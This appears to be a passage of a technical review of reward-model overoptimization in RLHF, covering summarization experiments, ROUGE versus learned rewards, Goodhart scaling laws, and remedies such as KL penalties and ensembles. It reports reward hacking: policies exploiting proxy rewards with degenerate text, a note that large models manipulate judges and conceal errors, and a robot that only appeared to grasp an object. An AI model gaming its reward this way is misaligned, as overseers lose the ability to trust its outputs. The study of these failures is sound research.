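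The contractors agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent. Agreement ranged from about 65 percent, for the weakest labellers on the hardest pairs, to about 85 percent, for the best labellers on the easiest. Within the training data, two contractors agreed on 72 percent of pairs. Where enough contractors had judged the same pair, taking the majority view of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. Stiennon and colleagues still collected only one label for most pairs, because they preferred having more comparisons to having cleaner ones.

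A rough calculation suggests that this was a reasonable choice. Suppose one summary in each pair is better and each person picks it 83 percent of the time, independently of the others. Two people would then agree on 72 percent of pairs, and the majority of three people would agree with a fourth on 78 percent, close to the observed 77 percent. Most of the disagreement therefore looks like random labelling error, which averages out with more data. Shared mistakes would not show up in these figures, because people who make the same mistake agree with each other.

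### What ROUGE counts

The written reward was ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), which scores a summary by the words it shares with a reference summary. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) describes two common versions: ROUGE-1 counts shared single words and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. Precision $P$ is the share of the new summary's words that also occur in the reference, recall $R$ is the share of the reference's words that occur in the new summary, and the score combines them:

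$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the reference is "The landlord is suing the tenant." The sentence "The tenant is suing the landlord" gets the lawsuit backwards but contains exactly the same words, so its ROUGE-1 score is a perfect 1. Four of its five word pairs also match, for a ROUGE-2 score of 0.8. "A renter faces a lawsuit from his landlord" is correct, but it scores only 0.14 and 0 because it shares one word with the reference and no pairs.

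The learned reward did much better on this kind of error. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in reference summaries, their larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored the original higher 97 percent of the time, even though nobody had written a rule about who did what to whom.

ROUGE carries some information about quality, but less as the summaries get better. It agreed with contractors about 57 percent of the time when they compared pairs of summaries from models that only imitated posters. On pairs from the policy trained with human feedback, it agreed about 50 percent of the time, no better than chance. The reward models also did worse on those pairs, but still agreed with the contractors 62 percent of the time. A score that can separate poor summaries from decent ones can thus be useless for separating decent ones from good ones, which matters more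 as a policy improves during training.

### Pushing harder on the reward model

For the first optimization experiment, the researchers trained several policies against a single reward model, an earlier version of the one used for their main results, and varied only the penalty on KL divergence. Contractors then compared each policy's summaries with those the posters had written.

Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the reward model's predictions of how much people would like the summaries kept rising, but people liked them less. Under the heaviest optimization, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences. The three-answer table shows the same pattern, but here contractors supplied the gold reward.

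OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) puts the turning point at a KL divergence of around 10 nats for reinforcement learning in settings such as summarization. At that divergence, the policy's typical summary is about 22,000 times likelier than it was at the start. The change to each token is much smaller, because 10 nats spread over 48 tokens is about 0.2 nats per token, which raises the probability of a typical token by less than a quarter.

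According to OpenAI, summary quality peaked when the predicted reward was about equal to that of the 99th percentile of the posters' summaries. The reward model was therefore a usable guide roughly as long as its scores stayed within the range it gave human-written summaries. Above that range, it was scoring text unlike any in the human comparisons used to train it.

One post shows how summaries degrade under extreme optimization. An athletic 28-year-old man in San Jose who likes doing flips off bridges asks whether he is too old to start gymnastics. A normally trained policy wrote that a 28-year-old would like to try gymnastics for the first time and wonders whether it is too late given that he lives in San Jose, which is slightly off because the city has nothing to do with his age. The overoptimized policy's summary began: "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby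 citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" It then claimed harm to his long-term fitness "both personally and academically" and ended with an obscene request to change a "policy" that the post never mentions.

Any labeller would have rejected this summary at a glance, so fresh comparisons would have exposed the fault. The policy also seems to have learned a formula, since its summary of another post, about an employee, used the same "stubbornly postponees" and ended with much the same plea about a policy. Stiennon and colleagues note that such summaries still reflect the rough gist of the post, so the reward model still responded to content. But it no longer distinguished good English from bad, presumably because nearly all the summaries in its training data were readable.

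### Choosing the best of n by either score

The second experiment compared the two rewards directly. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes $n$ summaries of a post and the software keeps the one that scores highest. A larger $n$ means more optimization pressure. Nothing is trained, so neither score can gain or lose from an unstable training run. Pressure builds slowly, though. OpenAI gives the KL divergence between the selected outputs and the original ones as

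$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With 64 samples this is 3.2 nats. Reaching the 10 nats at which reinforcement learning typically started to do harm would take about 60,000 samples per post.

Selection by ROUGE peaked sooner than selection by any of the reward models, and at a substantially lower rate of human preference. This held even for an earlier reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about three quarters as much data. ROUGE did worse even though it had the advantage of using the poster's own summary, while the reward models used only the post and the candidate summary.

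Stiennon and colleagues plot the curves for both experiments but do not give the peak values. Their finished policies give an idea of how high the peak for the learned reward could be. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the posters' own 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model about ten times its size trained only to imitate posters. The figure for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy was 70 percent. These policies used later reward models and a moderate KL penalty, so the figures show what the method achieved when applied carefully, and the peak in the first experiment may have been lower.

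Even unlimited optimization against ROUGE could hardly have taken a policy that far. ROUGE gives its highest score to a summary that repeats the reference word for word, and a judge has no reason to prefer either of two identical summaries, so a policy that maximized ROUGE perfectly would tie with the posters at 50 percent. Part of the specification error in ROUGE is thus that it treats the reference as the best possible answer, even though Reddit posters' summaries are of very mixed quality. Comparisons don't require this assumption, since a contractor can recognize a summary as better than any that a poster wrote.

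If summary quality peaks later and higher under the learned reward than under the written metric, but still falls with further optimization, then learning improved the specification without completing it. That supports part of each position. The reward model captured things that word counts cannot, but its top-ranked summaries had the same faults, which a policy would find if it searched hard enough.

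A reward that produces a higher peak can also give a worse result once optimization continues past that peak. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares two learned rewards, both language models with 4 billion parameters, one used off the shelf and the other trained further as a judge. When both reasoned before giving a verdict, the policy optimized against the trained judge reached the higher peak, a gold rating of 803 Elo points, but then fell to 501. At the same training step, the policy optimized against the off-the-shelf judge was at 542. A developer who chooses the reward with the highest peak therefore also has to know when to stop optimizing. When the judges answered without reasoning first, the policy optimized against the trained judge stayed ahead throughout.

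### How far the summarization result reaches

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), an open reproduction, also found that training on human feedback produced large gains, which grew with model size. It used three model sizes and four random seeds, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But a language model, GPT-3.5, judged the summaries, and the study repeated only the training with a learned reward, not the comparison with ROUGE.

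A more serious limit is that the same group of contractors supplied the labels and judged the results, so any taste they shared counted as quality in both training and evaluation. For example, they tended to like longer summaries, and the policies learned to write up to the length limit. When the researchers controlled for length, the preference rate for the larger policy fell from 70 to 65 percent. The experiment can't show whether the longer summaries were better, because that depends on what a reader wants from a TL;DR. It measures reward-model error well but hardly measures labelling error. OpenAI makes the related point that the method optimizes for a well-defined notion of good behaviour but doesn't determine what that notion should be, which in this case the researchers had supplied.

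Summaries of Reddit posts are also short and easy to check, since a contractor can read the whole post in a minute or two. Labellers still found inaccurate summaries from the trained models and gave a perfect overall score only 45 percent of the time. On a task where judges miss more errors, the learned reward might lose some of its lead. OpenAI also did not compare its method with training a model to imitate high-quality human-written summaries collected on a similar budget, so some of the improvement might have been possible without a reward model.

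ROUGE is only one written metric, and a weak one. Outperforming it doesn't show how a learned reward compares with other written rewards, such as programs that check a mathematical answer or run a piece of code. Developers have returned to these programs for reasoning models.

Even word counting looks better in a recent experiment. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested BLEU, a relative of ROUGE from machine translation. BLEU measures how many of an answer's one- to four-word sequences occur in a reference, and penalizes answers that are too short. They used 889 requests people had made to chatbots, each with two answers and a record of which one the person preferred. With five references written by other language models, BLEU picked the preferred answer 74.2 percent of the time. Two strong reward models scored 76.7 and 77.6 percent, and always picking the longer answer scored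 65.1 percent.

BLEU's agreement with people depended heavily on the quality of the reference. It agreed with them more than 72 percent of the time when given a single reference from a leading model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 60.9 percent of the time when the reference came from a very small model, which was worse than judging by length. Some of ROUGE's failure in 2020 may therefore be due to the posters' summaries used as references rather than to counting words.

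Chang and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts, once with BLEU as the reward and once with the smaller reward model. On four instruction-following benchmarks graded by another language model, the average score rose from 34.3 to 44.6 with BLEU and to 45.9 with the reward model. A random reward produced only 35.3, so the model did learn something from BLEU. Two people also compared 120 pairs of answers from the two trained models without knowing which model wrote each answer. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5 percent of pairs, and the other in 52.5 percent.

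"At least as good" includes ties, which favors BLEU. The second annotator strictly preferred the reward model's answer in 57 of the 120 pairs, so if more than six of the other 63 were ties, the reward model won outright more often than BLEU. Both annotators co-wrote the paper, although they had not set up the comparison or seen any outputs beforehand. They agreed only moderately. A fair reading is that the two rewards performed about equally well.

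This narrows the advantage of learned rewards, but it doesn't quite show that written ones are better. BLEU is a formula, but it scores answers by comparing them with references, so the specification had moved into the choice of whose answers to copy. People had written 45 percent of the references in the training data, and language models such as ChatGPT had written the rest. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human feedback, so some human judgments reached the new model through the references, without a new reward model.

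Chang and colleagues also stopped training after one pass through 5,000 prompts and measured each policy then, so they can't say which reward would have held up longer under further optimization. Other work gives some reason for caution about BLEU and similar metrics. In *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025), researchers trained a model to answer spoken questions, using several word-matching scores as the reward in turn. Each reward gave the best result on its own score, usually at the expense of the others. All these scores are meant to track the same quality, so part of each gain probably came from quirks of the score, although no people judged the answers.

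Measuring human preference along a whole optimization curve requires paying for new comparisons at every point and for every reward. To avoid that expense, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* replaces the human judges with a fixed reward model and fits equations to the rise and fall of its scores.

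## How true quality rises and falls as a reward model is optimized

Distinguishing a preference rate of 52 percent from an even split takes about 2,500 human comparisons for a single point on a curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton therefore replaced the human labellers with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and defined true quality as its score.

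This gold model came from OpenAI's earlier work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The policy, usually a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the researchers always labeled the answer with the higher gold score as better. They used 90 percent of the resulting 100,000 comparisons to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and held out the rest to test how well these models predicted unseen labels. Then they optimized the policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

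They optimized with best-of-n sampling and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update to the policy small. They set the KL penalty to zero except in one experiment that tested it. They also shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. A gold reward of 1 therefore means the average answer is one standard deviation better than it was at the start.

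One of the prompts was a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With a proxy of 12 million parameters, the first answer was a ramble about mussels. The best of 10 was "A sponge", which is right. The best of 1,000 described a tornado, and it had a much higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a much lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). The best of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Scores for single prompts vary erratically like this, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts. The gold model is a stand-in for human judgment and also makes mistakes, such as scoring the pothole above the sponge.

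### Two formulas

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. If scores follow a bell curve, the winning score in best-of-n sampling rises roughly in proportion to $d$. This is because the best of $n$ answers lies roughly $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations above the mean, and the KL divergence, $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, is close to $\ln n - 1$ when $n$ is large.

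The gold reward $R$ followed a different formula for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Roughly, $\alpha$ is the rate at which optimization improves the answers and $\beta$ is the rate at which that benefit wears off. The researchers fitted both coefficients separately for each method, and the values also depend on the reward model.

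To find the peak, we set the derivative to zero. For best-of-n sampling,

$$R'(d) = \alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

and for reinforcement learning,

$$R'(d) = \alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

(A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/(2\beta)$ as the maximum best-of-n score, but that is the position of the peak, not its height.)

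With made-up coefficients of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold reward under best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.25, where $d = 2.5$ and the KL divergence is 6.25. At a KL divergence of 25, it is back to zero, where it started. Reaching the peak takes about 1,400 samples per prompt, and reaching 25 nats would take about 200 billion. At 60,000 samples, the gold reward is still 1.16. Best-of-n sampling can thus easily go past its peak, but going far past it takes too many samples to be practical.

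Nothing similar slows reinforcement learning, because each update starts from where the last one ended. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, also made up, the gold reward peaks at 1.79 at a KL divergence of 20 nats and returns to zero at 148. With $\beta = 0.5$, it peaks at only 1.36, at 7.4 nats. The KL divergence at the peak depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, so a modest change in the reward model can move the peak a long way.

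Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trying candidates on their data, so neither follows from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$ and probably fails for very small changes to the policy. Replacing $\ln d$ with $\ln(1+d)$ fixes the slope, but that version extrapolated substantially worse.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, a KL divergence of about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. This test used 60 times as many samples but extended $d$ by only about 30 percent. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the coefficients to the early part of each curve and predicted the later part. This is a weaker test because they had already seen the whole curve when they chose the formula.

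They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which rises roughly in line with $d$ and keeps rising after the gold reward starts to fall. This is awkward for developers, who can usually measure only the proxy score.

### KL divergence as a measure of pressure

At the same KL divergence from the starting policy, reinforcement learning has usually improved the policy less than best-of-n sampling, and the policy is further from the point where true quality starts to fall. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n sampling searches close to the starting policy, so its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

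A policy can also move far from its starting point without any effect on reward. Suppose it learned to open every answer with a harmless phrase that the starting policy used one time in a thousand. Its KL divergence from the starting policy would be $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats, which is more than that of best-of-1,000 sampling, but its answers would be no better or worse. Conversely, a small, well-aimed change can have a large effect on reward. KL divergence is therefore useful for comparing runs of the same method but a poor guide to how strongly two different methods optimize the reward.

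Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling look much more alike when optimization pressure is measured by the proxy reward. Reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, but then reaches a higher peak gold reward.

A smaller problem is that the best-of-n formula for KL divergence gives only an upper bound, which can be higher than the true value, according to *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024). If a policy gives only two answers, each half the time, then always choosing the better one gives a KL divergence of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, and drawing more samples can't raise it above that. For long answers, which rarely repeat, the bound should be close to the true value.

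### Other judges of quality

The rise and fall might conceivably be a result of errors in the gold model. If these errors grew as a policy's answers became stranger, a drop in the gold model's score would not mean the answers were worse. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) removes this doubt by using questions with known answers. A language model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers to each question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and a reward model picked one. The share of correct picks peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent at 512 samples, a KL divergence of only 5.2 nats. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the share fell from 17.3 percent to 1.7 percent.

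The curve also appears with a newer kind of reward that is partly written and partly learned. A developer lists criteria for a good answer to each prompt (a rubric), a language model judges which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy this way on medical questions. Every 20 steps, they tested it on questions from a different benchmark and had both the training judge, GPT-4o mini, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the answers. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

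Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in the stronger judge would shift its whole curve up or down but couldn't make it turn downwards. They concede that this argument doesn't rule out errors that change as the policy changes. The mathematics results are more convincing on this point, because a correct answer stays correct however oddly the policy writes it.

The same rise and fall appears in methods without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO) and its relatives, developers train the policy directly on the comparisons, and the policy's own probabilities act as an implicit reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three such methods on the Reddit summaries, with seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries, and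 a policy's win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. With loose constraints, win rates often peaked after only a quarter of the training data.

The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with half the error of a curve quadratic in KL divergence. But a curve quadratic in $d$, the same form as the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The evidence that true quality rises and then falls is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the logarithm in the reinforcement learning formula.

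An imperfect reward model doesn't have to produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount. Because it still ranks the answers perfectly, selecting by it can never make them worse on average. The paper also cites an analysis that allows for four shapes when a developer selects among finished answers: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for the selection methods it covers, true reward has at most one peak as pressure increases. If this holds for a given task, a developer who measures true quality and sees it rise and then fall has no reason to expect a second rise.

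### Larger reward models and more labels

Larger reward models let the policy improve for longer. Gao and colleagues held the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, and varied only the size of the reward model. With best-of-n sampling, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. With reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fitted all the reward models, and only $\beta$ fell as they grew. On this evidence, a larger reward model improves reinforcement learning mainly by delaying the decline in true quality. If the trend is reliable, developers can estimate the peak for a large reward model from experiments with small ones.

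Later work supports the benefit of larger reward models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The largest gave the best results on a chatbot benchmark that corrects for style, and about 3 percent higher accuracy on competition mathematics, but reward model size made little difference for code. The policy trained with the smallest reward model tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first kept getting more useful as they grew, even beyond the size of the policy they were training. Size had a less regular effect on judges that reasoned first.

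In the 2022 experiments, more labels also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. Until that threshold, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. All of them then improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. Repeating the same comparisons helped little. Training once on 2,000 comparisons brought the loss on held-out labels to 0.686, compared with $\ln 2$, or 0.693, for random guessing. Going through the same 2,000 four times brought it only to 0.684, while 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655 and led to a substantially higher gold reward after optimization. Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger reward models did not pass the threshold with much less data. They warn that this may be an artifact of their setup, because other experiments at OpenAI had found otherwise.

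They could not find a clean formula for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the number of labels. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) have since proposed a formula for the height of the peak, using the same design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with equal held-out loss would be equally robust to optimization, whether they had reached that loss through size or through data, and found weak evidence for this. Their reward models all shared one architecture and training method, and later evidence from different kinds of judge goes against the idea. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* tested judges on creative writing, using a 32-billion-parameter gold judge trained on Reddit votes. At every size, judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold judge on existing stories more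 often than judges that answered directly. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy reached a higher peak quality when trained against the direct judge. With 4-billion-parameter judges, the peak was 961 Elo points for the direct judge and 803 for the reasoning judge. Some half-trained reasoning judges also produced better policies than the finished, more accurate ones.

The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as in reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself caused the harm. A smaller check with a different gold judge was inconclusive. Still, Rafailov and colleagues also found no relationship between accuracy on comparisons and the quality of the policy when they held model size constant. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the outcome depends on a reward model's accuracy among the very best answers, which may explain this result. The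 poor answers in the three-answer example also did their damage at the top of the ranking.

### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and saw no sign that the larger one exploited a given reward model sooner, though a better optimizer might be expected to find more intricate exploits. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. They suggest this may be because a larger policy is a better model of the human-written answers used in its first fine-tuning, so it starts with better answers but is no better at optimizing.

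Larger policies also gained less in a later study at a much greater scale. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) used a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model and found that the average improvement shrank from 4.4 to 1.9 percent as the policy grew from 9 to 200 billion parameters.

It is less clear whether larger policies overoptimize more, because the original result is based on only two policy sizes. Yang and colleagues' ordinary training runs provide another comparison, with three policies of different sizes trained against the same judge. The table gives the stronger judge's peak score for each policy and its average score over steps 400 to 600.

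| Policy size | Medical, peak | Medical, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |

The middle policy lost the most points on both subjects, so the losses do not grow steadily with policy size. The largest policy lost the least as a share of the peak. This broadly agrees with the 2022 finding.

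Two other results seem to disagree with the claim about KL divergence, in opposite directions, but neither clearly contradicts it. Rafailov and colleagues found that a policy with 1 billion parameters began to overoptimize almost at once, while one with 6.9 billion was much less prone to it. But with DPO the policy is also the implicit reward model, so the larger policy had a larger reward model too, which should help, based on the 2022 experiments. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the larger policy peaked earlier when the judge reasoned first, near step 130 for 8 billion parameters and near step 320 for 4 billion. But that comparison is by training step, and two policies may reach very different KL divergences in the same number of steps. All these policies are also small by current standards.

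### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided it into four effects, which Gao and colleagues use to interpret their coefficients.

The regressional effect comes from noise. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. The expected gold reward of an answer with proxy reward $c$ is then

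$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = c] = c\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise varies as much as the quality, an answer with a proxy reward of 2 has an expected gold reward of 1, because half of the apparent gain comes from noise. A higher proxy reward still means a higher gold reward on average, so noise of this kind can't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues connect this noise to $\alpha$ because the proxy reward rises roughly linearly with $d$, and the amount by which its slope exceeds $\alpha$ measures how much of the optimization pressure went into selecting noise.

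The extremal effect appears when optimization takes the policy outside the range of the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may give even higher scores to answers far longer than any it was trained on, although the extra length no longer helps. The researchers attribute $\beta$, and so the decline, mainly to this effect. They find that $\beta$ is smaller for larger reward models, which they interpret as a gradual improvement in robustness.

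The causal effect also starts from a correlation. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so length correlates with quality in the training data even if it doesn't improve an answer. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better. The causal effect would look much like the regressional effect in these experiments, so it would also show up in $\alpha$.

The adversarial effect occurs when a policy manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see it because their models were too weak to do this, and they warned that the formulas might break down for models that could. That warning is more pressing now. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) lists manipulating the judge and concealing errors among the ways language models exploit their evaluators.

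The links to $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are interpretations, because the experiment did not vary noise and unfamiliar answers separately. Part of the case for the extremal effect is that normally distributed noise can't cause a decline, so something else must, though according to the paper, that could be another kind of noise. Taken literally, the formulas imply that harder optimization causes unlimited harm. That can't be right for answers of limited length, because one of them has to be the worst.

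### Labelling error outside the experiment

The gold model and the proxies all came from the GPT-3 family, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may be substantially correlated. If the gold model and the proxy overrate the same bad answers, the gold reward will stay high while real quality drops. The pothole answer to the riddle may be a small case of this, since both models gave it the highest score in the sample. The measured decline could therefore be smaller than the one people would notice. An average can also hide specific failures, such as the wrong-object attempts in *CriticHack*.

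The main limitation Gao and colleagues give is that their labels are right by definition, because the gold model both supplies the labels and sets the standard of quality. The curves therefore measure only reward-model error and leave out labelling error, which can range from ordinary slips to deep uncertainty about what people's preferences are. The paper's example is the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. If the gold model had learned from the same misleading camera angle, it would have scored the fake grasp as a success, and the gold curve would have shown no decline.

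## Whether more data, ensembles, penalties or fresh labels prevent the decline

In most of the experiments so far, researchers trained one reward model and then optimized a policy against it until true quality fell. Developers can also collect more comparisons, penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point, combine several reward models, or ask for new labels as the policy changes. Or they can train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

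Some of these remedies correct the reward model's errors, so the policy can reach a higher peak in true quality. Others leave the errors in place and stop the policy before it exploits them much. In the three-answer example, correcting the poor answer's score raised true quality more than any choice of λ could.

### More comparisons

Gao and colleagues found that more labels help but had no clean formula for how much. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a simple model. Every possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each response suits a given prompt with probability $p$. A developer has $M$ comparisons and lets the policy move at most $K$ nats from a starting policy that takes no account of the rewards. However cleverly the developer uses the labels, the average true reward can rise by at most

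$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof has two halves, one for each quantity inside the minimum. The first half concerns the KL budget. An inequality from information theory limits how much a change of $K$ nats can raise the average of any quantity $f$: the new average is at most $K$ plus the logarithm of the old average of $e^f$. Aouad and colleagues apply this to $t$ times the reward, measured from its mean. For a bell curve the logarithm is then $t^2\sigma^2/2$, and dividing by $t$ gives

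$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2} \quad\text{for every } t>0$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The second limit comes from the data. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. The labels carry no information about any other response, so a policy that picks a response outside the comparisons gets an average reward. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected reward of the best of the about $2pM$ suitable responses in the comparisons. A calculation like the first one, with $\ln(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$, gives this limit.

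The researchers show that a developer can come close to this bound by comparing every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses. With exact labels, this reveals the full ranking, and the policy then picks the best response its budget allows. For large budgets, the gain is within a factor of $\sqrt 2$ of the upper bound. The same holds if the labels are noisy in the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes, since the noise averages out over many comparisons.

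Logarithms grow slowly, and their square roots grow more slowly still. Suppose data is the limit and a developer goes from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons. Ignoring constants, the attainable gain rises by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 300{,}000}{\ln 30{,}000}} = \sqrt{\frac{12.61}{10.31}} \approx 1.11$$

Ten times as many labels yield about 11 percent more improvement. Doubling the improvement would require quadrupling the logarithm, which takes $30{,}000^4$ comparisons, or about $8\times10^{17}$. The formula also suggests that the useful KL budget, which limits how far the policy moves, grows with $\ln(pM)$, so ten times as many labels raise it by only 2.3 nats.

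Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 requests people had made to chatbots, compared 300 pairs of answers to each, and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in that peak across ten dataset sizes, compared with 80.3 percent for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1 percent for $M$. The fit was almost as good with the larger proxies and a little worse with noisy labels.

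The evidence for slow growth is strong, but it is weaker for the square root specifically. With the smallest proxy, plain $\ln M$ accounted for 99.0 percent of the variation, and a statistical test couldn't distinguish between the two formulas. With exact labels, the tests favored the square root for both larger proxies. Even if $\ln M$ were right, ten times the labels would yield only about 22 percent more, a small gain for that much more data.

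The proof also describes a simpler situation than the experiment. In the model, labels give information only about the responses that were compared. In the experiment, the test prompts were new, so the gains came from the reward model's ability to generalize, which the theory reduces to a single number, $p$. The researchers only selected among finished answers, so they did not test whether the law holds when reinforcement learning changes the policy. They also did not test whether it holds when people supply the labels.

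Quality falls only if the reward model scores some responses higher than its labels justify, so a shortage of data doesn't by itself explain the decline. Aouad and colleagues' construction uses a reward model that gives each response its expected true reward, given the labels. The average proxy reward then equals the average true reward, so a policy that gains on one also gains on the other. Quality would level off when the labels ran out, but it wouldn't drop.

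### A penalty for moving away

Developers who can't correct such scores can limit how much the policy changes to obtain them. A penalty on KL divergence does this without adding information to the reward model. In the three-answer table, changing the penalty just moves the policy to a different row.

Gao and colleagues saw the same thing in a real policy. They varied the penalty, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A penalized policy followed the same curve as an unpenalized one but settled at an earlier point, so the penalty affected true quality much like stopping the training early. At a given KL divergence, the penalized policy had a higher proxy reward but no measurably higher gold reward, so the penalty widened the gap between them.

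They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training. PPO's built-in limit on the size of each update also seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty on distance from the starting policy, and they can't explain why.

Stopping early works well only if training stops near the peak, and in later experiments penalties often reduced performance somewhat. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried several penalty weights with a single reward model. A weight of 0.2 prevented the decline, but the final gold reward was significantly lower than the best reached with a smaller weight.

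### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble offers a way to detect overconfident scores. If several reward models fit the same labels but give an unfamiliar answer very different scores, the labels probably don't settle how good it is. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores $R_1,\dots,R_m$ of $m$ reward models:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac1m\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{unc}} = R_{\text{mean}} - w\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m)$$

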